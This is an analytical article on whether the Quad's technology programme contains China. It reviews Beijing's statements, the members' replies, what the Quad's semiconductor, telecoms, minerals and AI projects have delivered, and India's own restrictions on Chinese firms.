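# Criticism of the Quad's technology diplomacy as containment of China

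## What Beijing says about the Quad and what the Quad says in reply

The Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, or Quad, is a partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. It has no founding treaty or secretariat, and its members have no duty to defend one another. Officials from the four countries first met as the Quad in 2007, stopped the following year and resumed in Manila in November 2017. Their leaders held their first summit, by video, on 12 March 2021 and their latest in Manila on 17 November 2026, after a gap of more than two years. Dasgupta (2026) reported on that meeting in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’* and, like most journalists, described the Quad as a grouping that many people see as a counterweight to China.

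The Quad's joint work on technology began at the 2021 summit, where the leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technology, the Quad's label for fields such as AI, semiconductors, 5G and 6G mobile networks, quantum technology and biotechnology. They asked the group to draft principles for the design, development and use of technology, coordinate on technical standards, encourage cooperation on telecoms networks and a wider choice of equipment suppliers, monitor trends in new fields, and organize talks on supply chains. None of these tasks mentions China. But Washington was then pressing other governments to keep Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, out of their 5G networks, and it is hard to read the task on equipment suppliers without thinking of Huawei.

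Beijing calls the Quad a tool of containment. Other critics object that its technology work is mostly announcements, that India will not join an anti-China bloc, or that the programme presses Southeast Asian states to choose sides. Containment here means a deliberate effort to hold back China's technological power. The charge combines three questions that need separate evidence: whether the programme targets China, whether it shuts Chinese firms out of markets and projects, and whether it holds China back. The answers can differ. The four governments might target China without holding it back, or they might keep Chinese suppliers out of their own networks for fear of espionage without caring how strong China becomes elsewhere.

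### The official Chinese line, 2018 to 2026

The best-known Chinese remark about the Quad was, strictly, about the "Indo-Pacific strategy" of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. On 8 March 2018 a Phoenix TV reporter asked Wang Yi, the foreign minister, whether he saw the strategy as an attempt to contain China. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2018), Wang compared such headline-grabbing ideas to "sea foam" on the Pacific and Indian oceans, which might attract notice for a while but "soon will dissipate". English versions vary. In *Quotes from Chinese FM's briefing on foreign policy*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the ideas "will be short-lived". In *As Aukus cools, can Quad be far behind?*, Velloor (2025) has them dissipating "like foam on the Pacific and Indian oceans" and presents the exchange as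 being about the Quad's revival. Asia Society's *China's Response to the Quad* also applies the comparison to the Quad itself.

That transfer is understandable, since the question named the four countries. But Wang spoke three years before the technology programme existed, so he could not have been judging it. In the rest of his answer, which is more relevant here, he pointed out that the four governments officially said the strategy targeted no one, and he hoped that their actions would match their rhetoric. Chinese commentators were still holding the Quad to that standard in November 2026.

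Wang was much harsher in Kuala Lumpur on 13 October 2020. The South China Morning Post's *‘Indo-Pacific Nato’* reports that he told the press the American strategy aimed to build "a so-called Indo-Pacific Nato", underpinned by the Quad, to preserve American dominance. He called the strategy a big underlying security risk. He said this in answer to a question, not in his prepared remarks. Many people quote him as saying "Asian NATO", but that is a paraphrase, and the phrase was already in use before he spoke, according to The Diplomat's *China and the Quad*.

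The comparison with NATO does not describe the Quad accurately, because NATO's members have promised to defend one another and the Quad's have not. Stephen Biegun, then the US deputy secretary of state, had said in New Delhi the day before Wang spoke that the new security partnerships need not follow the model of mutual-defence treaties. The Diplomat suggested that Wang, speaking in Malaysia, was playing up the fear of an Asian NATO because doing so might discourage Southeast Asian governments from joining an enlarged Quad. It also noted that Chinese officials had until then been guarded about the Quad and had directed their anger at the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, personally, whereas Wang presented all four members as a collective risk.

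On 23 September 2024, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the Quad "a tool the US uses to contain China and perpetuate US hegemony". He was answering a reporter's question about remarks on China that President Joe Biden had made at the Quad summit in Wilmington, Delaware. China Daily's *FM spokesperson on global relations* (2024), which carries the ministry's excerpts, also quotes him as saying that Washington was "lying through its teeth" when it claimed that the Quad did not target China.

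By 2026 the official language was cooler. Asked on 26 May about a new maritime monitoring initiative of the four countries, Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, said, "We do not support the creation of exclusive 'small circles' or bloc confrontation," as CGTN (2026) reported. The stock Chinese expression for "small circles", *xiao quanzi*, is sometimes translated as "cliques". "Bloc confrontation" is the ministry's phrase for rivalry between opposing groups of states. Liu Chang, the spokesperson of the Chinese embassy in Washington, used it again after the Quad's foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 31 October. In SCMP's *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio* (2026), Liu said that Beijing opposed exclusive groupings and that cooperation should "not target any third party".

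No official Chinese response to the Manila summit turned up in press coverage from the following days. The ministry briefs reporters every working day, so a routine answer may have gone unreported, but the embassy's statement on Atlanta is the latest official comment found.

### Has the tone softened?

Beijing's tone has probably softened, though less than a comparison of 2024 with 2026 at first suggests. Much depends on the question its spokespeople are asked. On the same day that Lin called the Quad a tool of containment, another reporter asked him about the members' plans for joint coast guard work. He replied, according to China Daily's excerpts, that cooperation should be conducive to peace, stability and prosperity, and that China was open to normal cooperation at sea so long as it did not target other countries. Mao gave nearly the same answer in May 2026 to a question on nearly the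 same subject, so those two answers show no softening.

The embassy's statement of autumn 2026 is better evidence of a change. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had just told reporters that the conduct that worried the Quad kept coming from one country. His comment gave the embassy as good an opportunity for a sharp reply as Biden's remarks had, but the embassy did not take it, possibly because Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen less than three weeks later.

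State media moved in the same direction, up to a point. *Global Times* is a tabloid in the Communist Party's *People's Daily* group, but its editorials do not bind the government. Its 2 November editorial, *'The Quad is not an anti-China coalition'* (2026), is conciliatory by the paper's standards. The editors were "willing to take Rubio at his word", called his denial a possible starting point, and linked the matter to a "crucial stage" in relations with Washington. They also wrote that the Quad had often served as a platform for containing and pressuring third parties. A week later Deshpande (2026), in *China’s QUAD unease tied to South China Sea insecurities*, reported another *Global Times* commentary that warned against meddling in the South China Sea before the Manila summit. The tone has softened, but nobody in Beijing appears to have withdrawn the charge of containment.

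### The Chinese argument about technology

Wang, Lin and Mao were answering questions about strategy, summits and maritime issues. Only state media and the academics they quote make a detailed case against the Quad's technology programme, and that case is stronger than the slogans.

In Atlanta, the four foreign ministers complained of economic coercion, arbitrary export restrictions and overcapacity without naming a country. Deng and Chu (2026) asked several Chinese scholars about the statement for *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards*, a news report in *Global Times*. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said it was clearly directed at Beijing. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said that if the Quad was not directed against China, then China should not be "the unnamed central subject of every meeting". It is hard to dispute that the statement was aimed at China.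 Shalal (2026) also reported, in the Reuters article *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, that Japan had been extremely critical of Chinese restrictions on mineral exports and that Washington was assembling a coalition of countries worried about China's dominance in rare earths.

At their May 2022 summit, the Quad's leaders promised closer cooperation on 5G, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology, and in international standards bodies. Afterwards, China Daily's *Quad moves show efforts to curb Chinese technology* cited experts who said the purpose was to marginalise China in global industrial and supply chains. The experts also expected this to hurt the four countries' own companies.

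The key word is "trusted", which the Quad uses for equipment and services from suppliers it considers safe. On 24 September 2024 a reporter asked Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, about an American draft declaration in favour of "reliable and trusted" undersea cables, which some media took as a way to keep Chinese companies out of the business. Lin replied that Washington had built "a small yard with high fences" against China and was denying developing countries the right to choose their own suppliers. The declaration was not a Quad document, but the Quad's leaders use the same adjective for AI and communications networks. If "trusted" excludes Chinese firms in the cable declaration, Lin's objection also applies to the Quad's use of the word.

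Critics also accuse the United States of double standards. Chen told Deng and Chu that Washington cites national security when it restricts exports but calls it coercion when China does so under its own laws. Xin made a similar charge about subsidies, arguing that the US government supports its own chipmakers under the CHIPS and Science Act and steers production towards preferred partners while accusing China of bending market rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, asked who had disrupted the supply chains in the first place.

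Zhou's question has no clear answer. China's controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, took effect in August 2023, ten months after Washington's main controls on chips. But Japanese companies' supplies of Chinese rare earths were interrupted as early as 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

The Chinese scholars have a point about consistency. The Quad condemns only "arbitrary" export restrictions, which leaves room to say that American ones are not arbitrary, but the leaders in Manila did not explain what makes a restriction arbitrary. A defender of the American controls would say that they cover a limited class of chips with military uses. But China also cites security to justify its controls on minerals, so the defender needs an argument about the particular goods and licences, and the Quad's texts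 do not include one. Washington imposed its controls on its own, however, so its inconsistency does not show that the Quad contains China.

Chinese commentators are also oddly unworried about the Quad's effect. Lin said in 2024 that exclusive groupings were bound to fail. The *Global Times* wrote that redrawing supply chains would not "magically create alternative capabilities", and that the members' interests differ too much for a united economic front, since India values its strategic autonomy and Australia values its recovered trade with China. On this account, Japan keeps pushing its own quarrels with China onto the group's agenda. If these commentators are right, the Quad intends to contain China but is unlikely to succeed.

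### The replies

The members' standard defence is that their texts name no country, and neither text of late 2026 names one. According to Shalal, the ministers in Atlanta expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion, "including through arbitrary export restrictions", and about "non-market policies and practices that result in overcapacity". In Manila, the leaders kept the phrase on coercion and export restrictions but dropped the one on overcapacity (*Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release*, 2026, website of the Prime Minister of Australia). They opposed attempts to change the status quo "by force or coercion" without saying where. Trump was to see Xi two days later, which may explain the restraint, though the Manila text was also a short press release with less room for detail.

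The silence proves rather little, judging by how governments write export controls. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and its rules named China. Japan followed on 23 July 2023 with licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands on 1 September 2023 with requirements for certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Neither government named China in its rules, but the industry understood that China was the target.

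Those controls also matter to the Quad's defence because they are the main instruments for holding back Chinese chipmaking, and the Quad did not produce them. Washington negotiated them with Tokyo and The Hague. The Netherlands is not a Quad member, and India and Australia, which are, had no part in the arrangement. The pattern has continued. Just before Trump left for Manila, his administration announced that data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia would need an American licence to buy advanced AI chips, a step meant to further restrict China's access to them. The rule came from the US Commerce Department and did not depend on the Quad. The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026) noted that the new curbs could complicate a fragile truce in the trade war.

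A critic can answer that the two efforts complement each other, because American controls deny chips to China while the Quad helps other countries buy from non-Chinese suppliers. That is possible, but the Quad would then have at most a supporting role in containment, and the evidence would have to come from what the programme funds.

Rubio's denial in Atlanta was franker than most. "It is not an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition," he said, in SCMP's report. He said the Quad was concerned with behaviour, but volunteered that the behaviour was "coming repetitively from one country" and that this would be obvious to everybody. The distinction between opposing a country's behaviour and containing it is real. A state that cuts off mineral exports in a dispute could stop doing so, whereas containment is directed at its power, whatever it does. But Rubio conceded that China is the subject, which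 is most of what Chen and Xin had asserted.

At the start of the Manila summit, Trump announced a programme to spread trusted AI in the region. Bloomberg's *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026) both quote him as wanting AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". He also wanted none of the four countries to be open to coercion by "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, and China dominates the supply of rare earths. His language on AI went further than the joint press release, which does not use the word "dominated". There, the four leaders spoke only of investing in and deploying "trusted Super Intelligence (SI)". That is the US government's term for AI, and a footnote explains that the other three members mean artificial intelligence by it.

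Three days later, back in Washington, Trump ranked the United States first in AI and China second, with no other country close, and said that "whoever wins SI wins", as IANS's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026) reported. If China is the only close rival, wanting like-minded nations to dominate means wanting China not to. But wanting to lead is different from wanting to hold a rival back, and some of his other remarks that day fit poorly with a joint campaign against China. He put limits on what the United States would share with its Quad partners, threatened a tax on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said that he and Xi had agreed to work together on AI safeguards.

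Earlier American officials had also departed from the denial. In 2020 Pompeo described the Quad as a means of countering the Chinese Communist Party, while Biegun, his deputy, warned against defining it solely as an initiative to contain China or defend against it. At Wilmington in 2024 Biden told his fellow leaders that China was behaving aggressively and testing the United States and its allies. The Edge Singapore reported that he was still talking about China when the feed cut out, and that officials publicly played down the idea that Beijing was the summit's focus. On the test of aim, the Chinese reading is largely right about the United States under both parties. It is less well supported for the Quad as a whole, because nearly all of the open statements are American and the other three governments have endorsed only the carefully worded texts.

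Statements like these show little beyond declared aims. A government may practise containment while denying it, or never fund the dominance its president talks about. The leaders in Manila used the word "trusted" three times without saying which suppliers it excludes. Whether the programme excludes Chinese firms therefore depends on the contracts and grants that follow, and whether it holds China back depends on how much business those firms lose as a result.

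## What the technology programme has promised and delivered

At the Quad foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May 2026, Marco Rubio said the four countries wanted the group to be "a forum of action" and not just a platform for discussion, according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026). Critics who call the technology programme a string of announcements doubt that the Quad has become one. If they are right, China's charge of containment is weaker, because a programme that has mostly not been carried out cannot take much business from Chinese firms.

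The critics are right about semiconductors, where the governments have made several announcements but published very little. Their case is weaker on telecoms and research, where some small projects have received money and made progress.

| Promise | Announced | Money | Responsible body | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative | September 2021 | None stated | The four governments | Leaders said in May 2022 that the mapping was done; no published map found |
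| Technology principles | September 2021 | None needed | Technology working group | Text published the same day |
| Quad Investors Network | May 2022 | Private capital | Independent network of investors | Start-up campus memorandum, voluntary investment principles and quantum report, 2024 |
| Open RAN in Palau | May 2023 | About $20 million | The four governments, with Palau | Selection of suppliers, February 2026 |
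| AI-ENGAGE farming research | Funding call, September 2024 | More than $7.5 million offered, more than $6 million awarded | Four national research agencies | Awards to six projects |
| Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network | September 2024 | None stated | The four governments | Memorandum of cooperation; no published result found |
| Critical Minerals Initiative | July 2025; framework May 2026 | No sum in the May 2026 fact sheet; $10 million from the US for recycling, October 2026 | The four governments | Framework announced; no published project result found |
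| SI Accelerator | October 2026 | Part of a pledge of more than $85 million | Not specified | Too early to judge |

The technology principles were the easiest promise to keep because they are non-binding and require no spending. In them, the four governments commit to designing and using technology in line with democratic values and condemn its misuse for authoritarian surveillance.

Palau is a better test. The leaders announced in May 2023 that they would help the Pacific island state build a mobile network with Open RAN, which lets an operator mix parts from different vendors rather than depend on one, such as Huawei. By the Wilmington summit of September 2024 they had committed about $20 million. Progress has been slow. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) records the selection of "trusted suppliers" in February 2026, nearly three years after the announcement, but doesn't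 name them or give a date for the start of service. Still, the commitment is large for a country of about 18,000 people, at more than $1,000 per person.

It has proved harder to repeat. In 2024 the leaders also raised possible 5G work in Tuvalu. When the foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October 2026, they were still planning to identify priority countries and develop a "pipeline" of trusted 5G projects (Jha, 2026, *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*).

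AI-ENGAGE, a scheme for research on AI, robotics and sensors in farming, is the clearest case of a technology promise that led to grants. The governments offered more than $7.5 million in 2024 and had awarded more than $6 million by May 2026, roughly $1 million a project. The projects are meant to give farmers tools to improve yields and control pests. Whatever the Quad's motives, this work seems unlikely to hold China back.

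The Quad Investors Network (QUIN), a private body that tries to steer capital towards emerging technologies in the four countries, has delivered less. In September 2024 it announced three initiatives, none of them an investment in a technology company: a memorandum for a start-up campus in Tokyo, a plan for a venture accelerator there and a set of voluntary investment principles.

The 2025 foreign ministers' fact sheet called the new minerals initiative "an ambitious expansion" of the partnership (reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *2025 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting*, 2025). The framework that followed ten months later is supposed to guide the members in using economic policy tools and coordinating investment in mining, processing and recycling. It is an agreement about how to choose projects, and the May fact sheet lists no mine or refinery under it. Minerals were also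 prominent in Trump's remarks in Manila, which *Quad's big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026) presented as bold plans. The leaders' joint release from the same day mentions "critical supply chains" but does not contain the word "minerals".

### Finding the weak points in chip supply chains

The critics' case is strongest on the semiconductor promises. In September 2021 the leaders launched a joint initiative to "map capacity, identify vulnerabilities, and bolster supply-chain security" for chips and their vital components. This was sensible because a finished chip may depend on American design software, Japanese chemicals, a Dutch lithography machine and a Taiwanese factory, and a government often does not know which supplier would be hardest to replace until a shipment stops.

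At the Tokyo summit of May 2022, the leaders issued a statement of principles on technology supply chains and said they had mapped the Quad's capacity and vulnerabilities. A search found no published version of the map.

At Wilmington in 2024, the leaders welcomed a memorandum of cooperation for a Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network, through which the members would work together on supply risks. In principle this was progress, from studying the weak points to preparing for a failure at one of them. But all four governments had signed a wider supply-chain agreement with ten other countries in November 2023, and it already provided for a crisis response network. It is not obvious what the Quad's version added. The May 2026 fact sheet does not mention semiconductors.

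In Atlanta in October 2026, the ministers said they would launch an effort to identify chokepoints in semiconductor and AI supply chains before they cause disruptions. Apart from AI, this is very close to the 2021 task, which the leaders had declared finished in 2022. The leaders' release from Manila, less than three weeks later, did not mention semiconductors either.

There is a fair defence of the repetition. A map from early 2022 would have needed redoing, because it would predate Washington's main chip controls, China's restrictions on gallium and germanium, and the rush to build AI data centres, which has made high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging much scarcer. Governments also have good reason to keep such a map secret, since it would show adversaries which components' loss would hurt the four countries most.

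Secrecy better explains the missing map than the other missing information. The governments could say whether the contingency network has staff or has run an exercise, and how the new effort builds on the old one, without telling Beijing which chemical to withhold. No such account was found. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the programme is working in confidence or has lapsed, though the return of the 2021 task in 2026 makes a lapse more likely.

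### The Accelerator's $85 million

Jha reported that the ministers in Atlanta made the newest promise, saying they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to trusted technology, "including through" the SI Accelerator. The Accelerator's own budget may therefore be smaller. The ministers did not give each country's contribution or explain how they would distribute the assistance. In Manila the leaders added that the Accelerator would coordinate and fund AI access, deployment and technical help across the Indo-Pacific, but the text published by the Prime Minister of Australia gives no figure.

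In September 2026, a month before Atlanta, the US government made awards worth $775 million to five quantum technology firms. That is about nine times the $85 million that the four Quad governments intend to spend on trusted technology across a region with more than half the world's people. At $40,000 for an advanced AI chip, a plausible figure for recent years, $85 million would buy about 2,100 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The largest AI companies install hundreds of thousands of chips. The Accelerator cannot supply the region with computing power, so it could matter only through advice, training, or public money that draws in private lenders.

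The comparison with the quantum awards has limits. The awards support companies in the United States, while the Accelerator is foreign assistance, and governments nearly always spend more on their own industries than on those of other countries. The awards are also further along than a statement of intent. A small budget can still have a large effect in a particular place. People in export credit have long known that a few million dollars for a feasibility study or a loan guarantee can decide which supplier a ministry chooses. The nine-to-one ratio shows that Washington did not make the Quad its main vehicle for spending on advanced technology, but it does not show that the $85 million will fail or leave Chinese suppliers' sales unaffected.

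### The analysts' case, and Pax Silica

Doubts about delivery arose soon after the programme began. Ngor Luong and Husanjot Chahal of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of the Quad's Technology Cooperation Hangs in the Balance* (2022) that moving from statements to collective action was "no easy task". They cited India's position on Russia, each member's trade with China and differences in data-sharing law.

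Their research also found that between 2010 and 2020, AI researchers in Australia, India and Japan published with American colleagues at least five times as often as they did with one another. The three countries also invested little in each other's AI companies. In research, the Quad looked like three separate partnerships with the United States. China was the leading AI research partner of the United States and the second-leading partner of the other three. These figures predate any effect the programme could have had, but they explain why a four-way programme is harder to run than three bilateral ones. AI-ENGAGE, with six projects, is too small to have altered the pattern much.

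In February 2026 the United States Studies Centre in Sydney held a private discussion with about three dozen officials, academics, industry representatives and other specialists from the four Quad countries. In its account, from about June 2026, the centre wrote that the Quad had "struggled to deliver on many of its announcements", and that participants thought this helped the group's critics and rivals. One participant described the Quad as "afraid to fail, but also afraid to succeed". Participants wanted a shorter list of priorities. The centre called the Investors Network "waning" and concluded that the Quad risked proving its critics right if it did not deliver tangible results for the region.

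The centre wants the Quad to do more, particularly at sea, so its account is hardly hostile. The account gives no names for the opinions it reports and does not cover the technology projects individually, so it is better evidence of frustration among insiders than of what any project achieved. The day after the Manila summit, Dasgupta reported that experts still saw vague plans on critical minerals and AI, along with Trump's transactional style, as risks to the group.

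Another criticism is that the important work has moved to Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals that the US State Department launched in December 2025. All four Quad members now belong to it. It overlaps almost completely with the Quad's semiconductor and minerals initiatives, and its membership suits the purpose better. South Korea, which makes much of the world's advanced memory, is in Pax Silica but not in the Quad. If the Quad members searched for chokepoints alone, they would have to treat South Korean, Taiwanese and Dutch companies as outsiders, even though these companies are among the most likely chokepoints.

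The ministers in Atlanta did not treat Pax Silica as a competitor and, according to Jha, stressed its importance to future growth. Pax Silica could handle the industrial supply chain while the Quad helps smaller countries buy and run the resulting technology. Palau and the Accelerator fit that arrangement well, but the new search for chokepoints does not. It is also too early to say that Pax Silica has succeeded where the Quad failed, because it too began with a non-binding declaration, and having more members does not show that it has delivered anything.

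The shift of work on chips to Pax Silica matters more to the charge of containment than the rivalry does. Pax Silica, like the American export controls, may give a Chinese critic a strong case against Washington, but the case against the Quad's own programme weakens as more of that work moves.

### The reply, and the problem of credit

Defenders of the Quad answer that summits and fact sheets are a poor measure of it. Despite its complaints, the United States Studies Centre found that the four countries had at least one working-group engagement a month during the first year of Trump's second term, when the leaders were not meeting. This shows that officials kept working without much attention from their leaders, though not necessarily that every group met monthly.

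It is unclear how far this helps the technology programme. The centre cites support after the earthquake in Myanmar, coast guard cooperation, a counterterrorism meeting, a logistics exercise, a disaster-response exercise and the launch of the Critical Minerals Initiative. Only the last belongs to the technology and minerals agenda, and the example is the initiative's launch rather than any results from it.

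Defenders can also say that coordination leaves little to show publicly, for example when officials from the four countries agree on a position before a standards body meets or warn each other about a supplier. The May 2026 fact sheet includes two such projects, one on 6G standards and one on a technical "translation guide" for digital identity systems. The argument is reasonable, but a group that did nothing could make it too. It is persuasive only if someone can identify a decision that would have been different had the four countries not talked.

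The members also often deliver through national agencies, which makes it difficult to say what belongs to the Quad. The ports programme in Fiji is one example, though it is not a technology project. Jha reported that an American agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, is supporting a framework for port development while Australia studies the feasibility of a new transshipment port. Each government pays for its own part, and the ministers announce both parts together. The $10 million for minerals recycling is likewise an American commitment that the other three members welcomed.

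In 2024 the Quad's leaders said that its members had committed more than $140 million to undersea cables in the Pacific and that, with help from other partners, all Pacific island countries would have a connection by the end of 2025. In May 2026 the Quad's ministers gave the date as 2026. The promise covers Nauru, which had no cable and depends on the East Micronesia Cable for its connection. An earlier tender for that route, led by the World Bank, ended in 2021 without a contract after Washington warned the island governments about a bid from HMN Technologies, formerly Huawei Marine Networks. Australia, Japan and the United States then agreed to pay for a cable themselves, and the Japanese company NEC won the contract in 2023.

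Here a Chinese bidder lost, partly because of American pressure, but the Quad's role is less clear. Three of its members funded the project without India, and they made the decision more than a year before the Quad set up its cable partnership in May 2023. The project would almost certainly have gone ahead without the partnership. Defenders and critics of the Quad both tend to cite only the part of this record that suits them. Defenders who count Nauru's connection as a Quad achievement have to accept that the exclusion of HMN is also part of the Quad's record, while critics who cite that exclusion as Quad containment have to explain what the Quad contributed.

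A workable rule is to credit the Quad with a project if the members decided on it jointly before funding it, and if that decision changed how they spent their money. AI-ENGAGE qualifies because the four research agencies ran a common call for proposals. The Palau project probably qualifies too, but the East Micronesia Cable does not. The contingency network would qualify if there were any sign that it operates. By this rule, the list of completed Quad technology projects is short but not empty.

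### From projects to effects on China

Such a record can show which projects have money, how far they have got and, once the governments name the winners, whether any are Chinese companies. Showing that the Quad holds China back also requires knowing who would otherwise have won the business and how much the loss cost. Neither is clear in Palau. Palau recognises Taiwan and has a close defence relationship with the United States, so Huawei might have had little chance there anyway.

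The amounts are tiny for Huawei, even if it would otherwise have won the whole $20 million Palau project. Its revenue in 2024 was about 860 billion yuan, or nearly $120 billion, and the project is worth less than 0.02 per cent of that. The telecoms programme would need dozens of contracts in much larger markets to have a noticeable effect on the company's revenue.

The work on standards and chip supply chains could matter far more. If the four countries shaped 6G to favour their own companies' patents, or used a shared map of chokepoints to decide what to deny China, the effect might be large with almost no public spending. The governments have published least about these parts of the programme, so such an effect cannot be ruled out. But nobody has yet identified a Quad decision that caused China to lose a contest over a standard or prevented it from buying a component.

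## How India's conduct bears on the charge of containment

India has done far more than any Quad project to shut Chinese technology companies out of a large market. It is the only one of the United States' three Quad partners without a defence treaty with Washington, and people who reject the charge of containment often argue that a group that includes India cannot be an anti-China bloc. That argument has more support in Indian ministers' speeches than in India's record since 2020.

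India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, stated the official position at the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022. According to The Newsmen's *'Quad is not Asian NATO'* (2022), he urged his audience not to slip into "that lazy analogy of an Asian-NATO", which he said "interested parties" were promoting.

India's conduct reflects strategic autonomy, its policy of choosing partners issue by issue and joining no alliance. According to Tellis (2025), in *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities*, Indian policymakers assume that Washington helps India because a stronger India is useful against China. They therefore feel that they owe little in return, and that they can take American technology while dealing with Russia, Iran or China as they please. The policy depends on Washington tolerating this, and in 2025 Trump threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on any country that sided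 with the "Anti-American policies" of BRICS, a group that includes India, China and Russia.

India has turned down a good deal of military cooperation on these grounds, though its record on technology is quite different. Sullivan de Estrada (2023), in *India and order transition in the Indo-Pacific*, records that India let Australia join the Malabar naval exercise with the United States and Japan but formally separated the exercise from the Quad. It also declined American invitations to patrol the South China Sea and kept buying Russian weapons.

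### Restrictions and reopenings since 2020

| Date | What India did | Effect on ties with China |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2020 | Required government approval for all investment from countries with which it shares a land border | Restricts |
| June to November 2020 | Blocked more than 200 Chinese apps | Restricts |
| 4 May 2021 | Approved 5G trials without Huawei or ZTE | Restricts |
| June 2021 | Began requiring telecoms operators to buy from "trusted sources" | Restricts |
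| October 2024 | Agreed with China to disengage troops at the border; Modi met Xi in Kazan | Reopens |
| 31 August 2025 | Modi met Xi in Tianjin | Reopens |
| 20 February 2026 | Signed the Pax Silica declaration | May restrict |
| 10 March 2026 | Eased the investment rule of 2020 | Reopens |

The investment rule names no country, and the government presented it as protection against opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic. But investors from Pakistan and Bangladesh already needed approval, so China was the only large source of capital the rule newly affected. Bhandari (2026) writes in *India's Press Note 3 Gamble* that the rule "was always about China".

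India's investment rule came two months before the fighting in the Galwan Valley on 15 June 2020, which killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese, although people often trace all of India's restrictions to that clash. Bhandari thinks the clash gave the rule its real force. It also led to the app bans, which began two weeks later when the government blocked 59 apps, including TikTok, which had more users in India than in any other country outside China.

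Galwan probably changed telecoms policy too. In December 2019 the telecoms minister said that Huawei could take part in India's 5G trials. When the government approved the trials in May 2021, the operators' partners included Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung but no Chinese company. India never published a ban on Huawei. But its rules on trusted sources have "effectively shut out" Huawei and ZTE, according to the Hindustan Times report *Quad calls out export curbs, Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026).

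India's cabinet approved those telecoms rules in December 2020, three months before the Quad's leaders set up their technology working group. India did not decide in isolation, since the United States was lobbying governments against Huawei at the time, but it decided without the Quad. The deadly border clash with China was reason enough for India to distrust Chinese network equipment.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, is the only restriction in the table that India took on as part of a group, though it may not be a restriction at all. India was not among the first signatories in December 2025. In *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), Bhandari wrote that few had expected it to join so soon. Joseph reported in *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that India signed in New Delhi on the last day of an international AI summit, along with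 a separate statement on AI with the United States.

Eighteen days later the cabinet made Chinese investment easier. Previously a foreign fund with even one Chinese shareholder needed approval. Now it does not if Chinese investors hold no more than 10 per cent and have no control. The change is narrow, because companies registered in China or Hong Kong still need permission (Rediff's *Terms Relaxed For Chinese Investment, But India Wary About Security*, 2026). For investments in electronics, capital goods and solar manufacturing, the government promised a decision within 60 days as long as Indians keep majority ownership (Outlook Business' *India Amends Press Note 3, Allows FDIs to Select Sectors*, 2026).

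The old rule had kept Chinese investment out without reducing India's dependence on Chinese goods. Bhandari puts Chinese direct investment at $2.51 billion, or 0.32 per cent of all the foreign equity India has received since 2000. India's trade deficit with China grew from $85 billion in the financial year 2023–24 to an estimated $116 billion or more in calendar 2025. In the first ten months of 2025 India imported $38 billion of Chinese electronics, much of it components for the factories that are meant to make India an alternative to China.

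India's most awkward dependence on China is for minerals. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and its curbs on rare earth magnets disrupted Indian carmakers in 2025. Shipments of Chinese specialty fertilisers were also held up that year. India therefore had its own reasons, separate from Japan's or Washington's, to sign the Quad's complaints about arbitrary export restrictions.

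India and China are also both members of BRICS, which India helped found, and of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group that India joined in 2017. Modi attended the organisation's 2025 summit in Tianjin on his first visit to China in seven years.

For much of the period, India's restrictions seem simply to have followed its relations with China at the border. India imposed most of them when those relations were collapsing and began to relax some after the border deal of October 2024. Analysts usually describe India's conduct as hedging, meaning that it keeps useful ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either. But India clearly moved toward both at once only in early 2026, with Pax Silica and the investment rule.

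### Two years without a summit

The Quad's leaders did not meet between September 2024 and November 2026, although India was supposed to host a summit in that period. Delhi Policy Group's *Whither the Quad* records that the leaders promised at Hiroshima in 2023 to meet in India in 2024. Biden wanted to hold that summit in Delaware, so India agreed to host in 2025 instead.

In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. Trump's claim to have brokered the ceasefire between India and Pakistan that May also irritated Modi's government. At the end of August the New York Times reported that Trump no longer planned to travel to India for the Quad summit in the autumn.

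The trade dispute explains the missed summit of 2025 well but the months that followed poorly. Washington and New Delhi announced a trade deal in early February 2026 that cut the tariff to 18 per cent, yet the leaders still took nine months to meet. Jaishankar said in Munich on 14 February that the summit was "not cancelled", since nobody had formally scheduled it, and warned against reading too much into the gap (Lokmat Times' *Do stay tuned*, 2026). NDTV's opinion article *The Quad Is Slowly Going Quiet* (2026), published that May, linked the Quad's loss of momentum to reduced American interest and Trump's renewed contacts with Xi.

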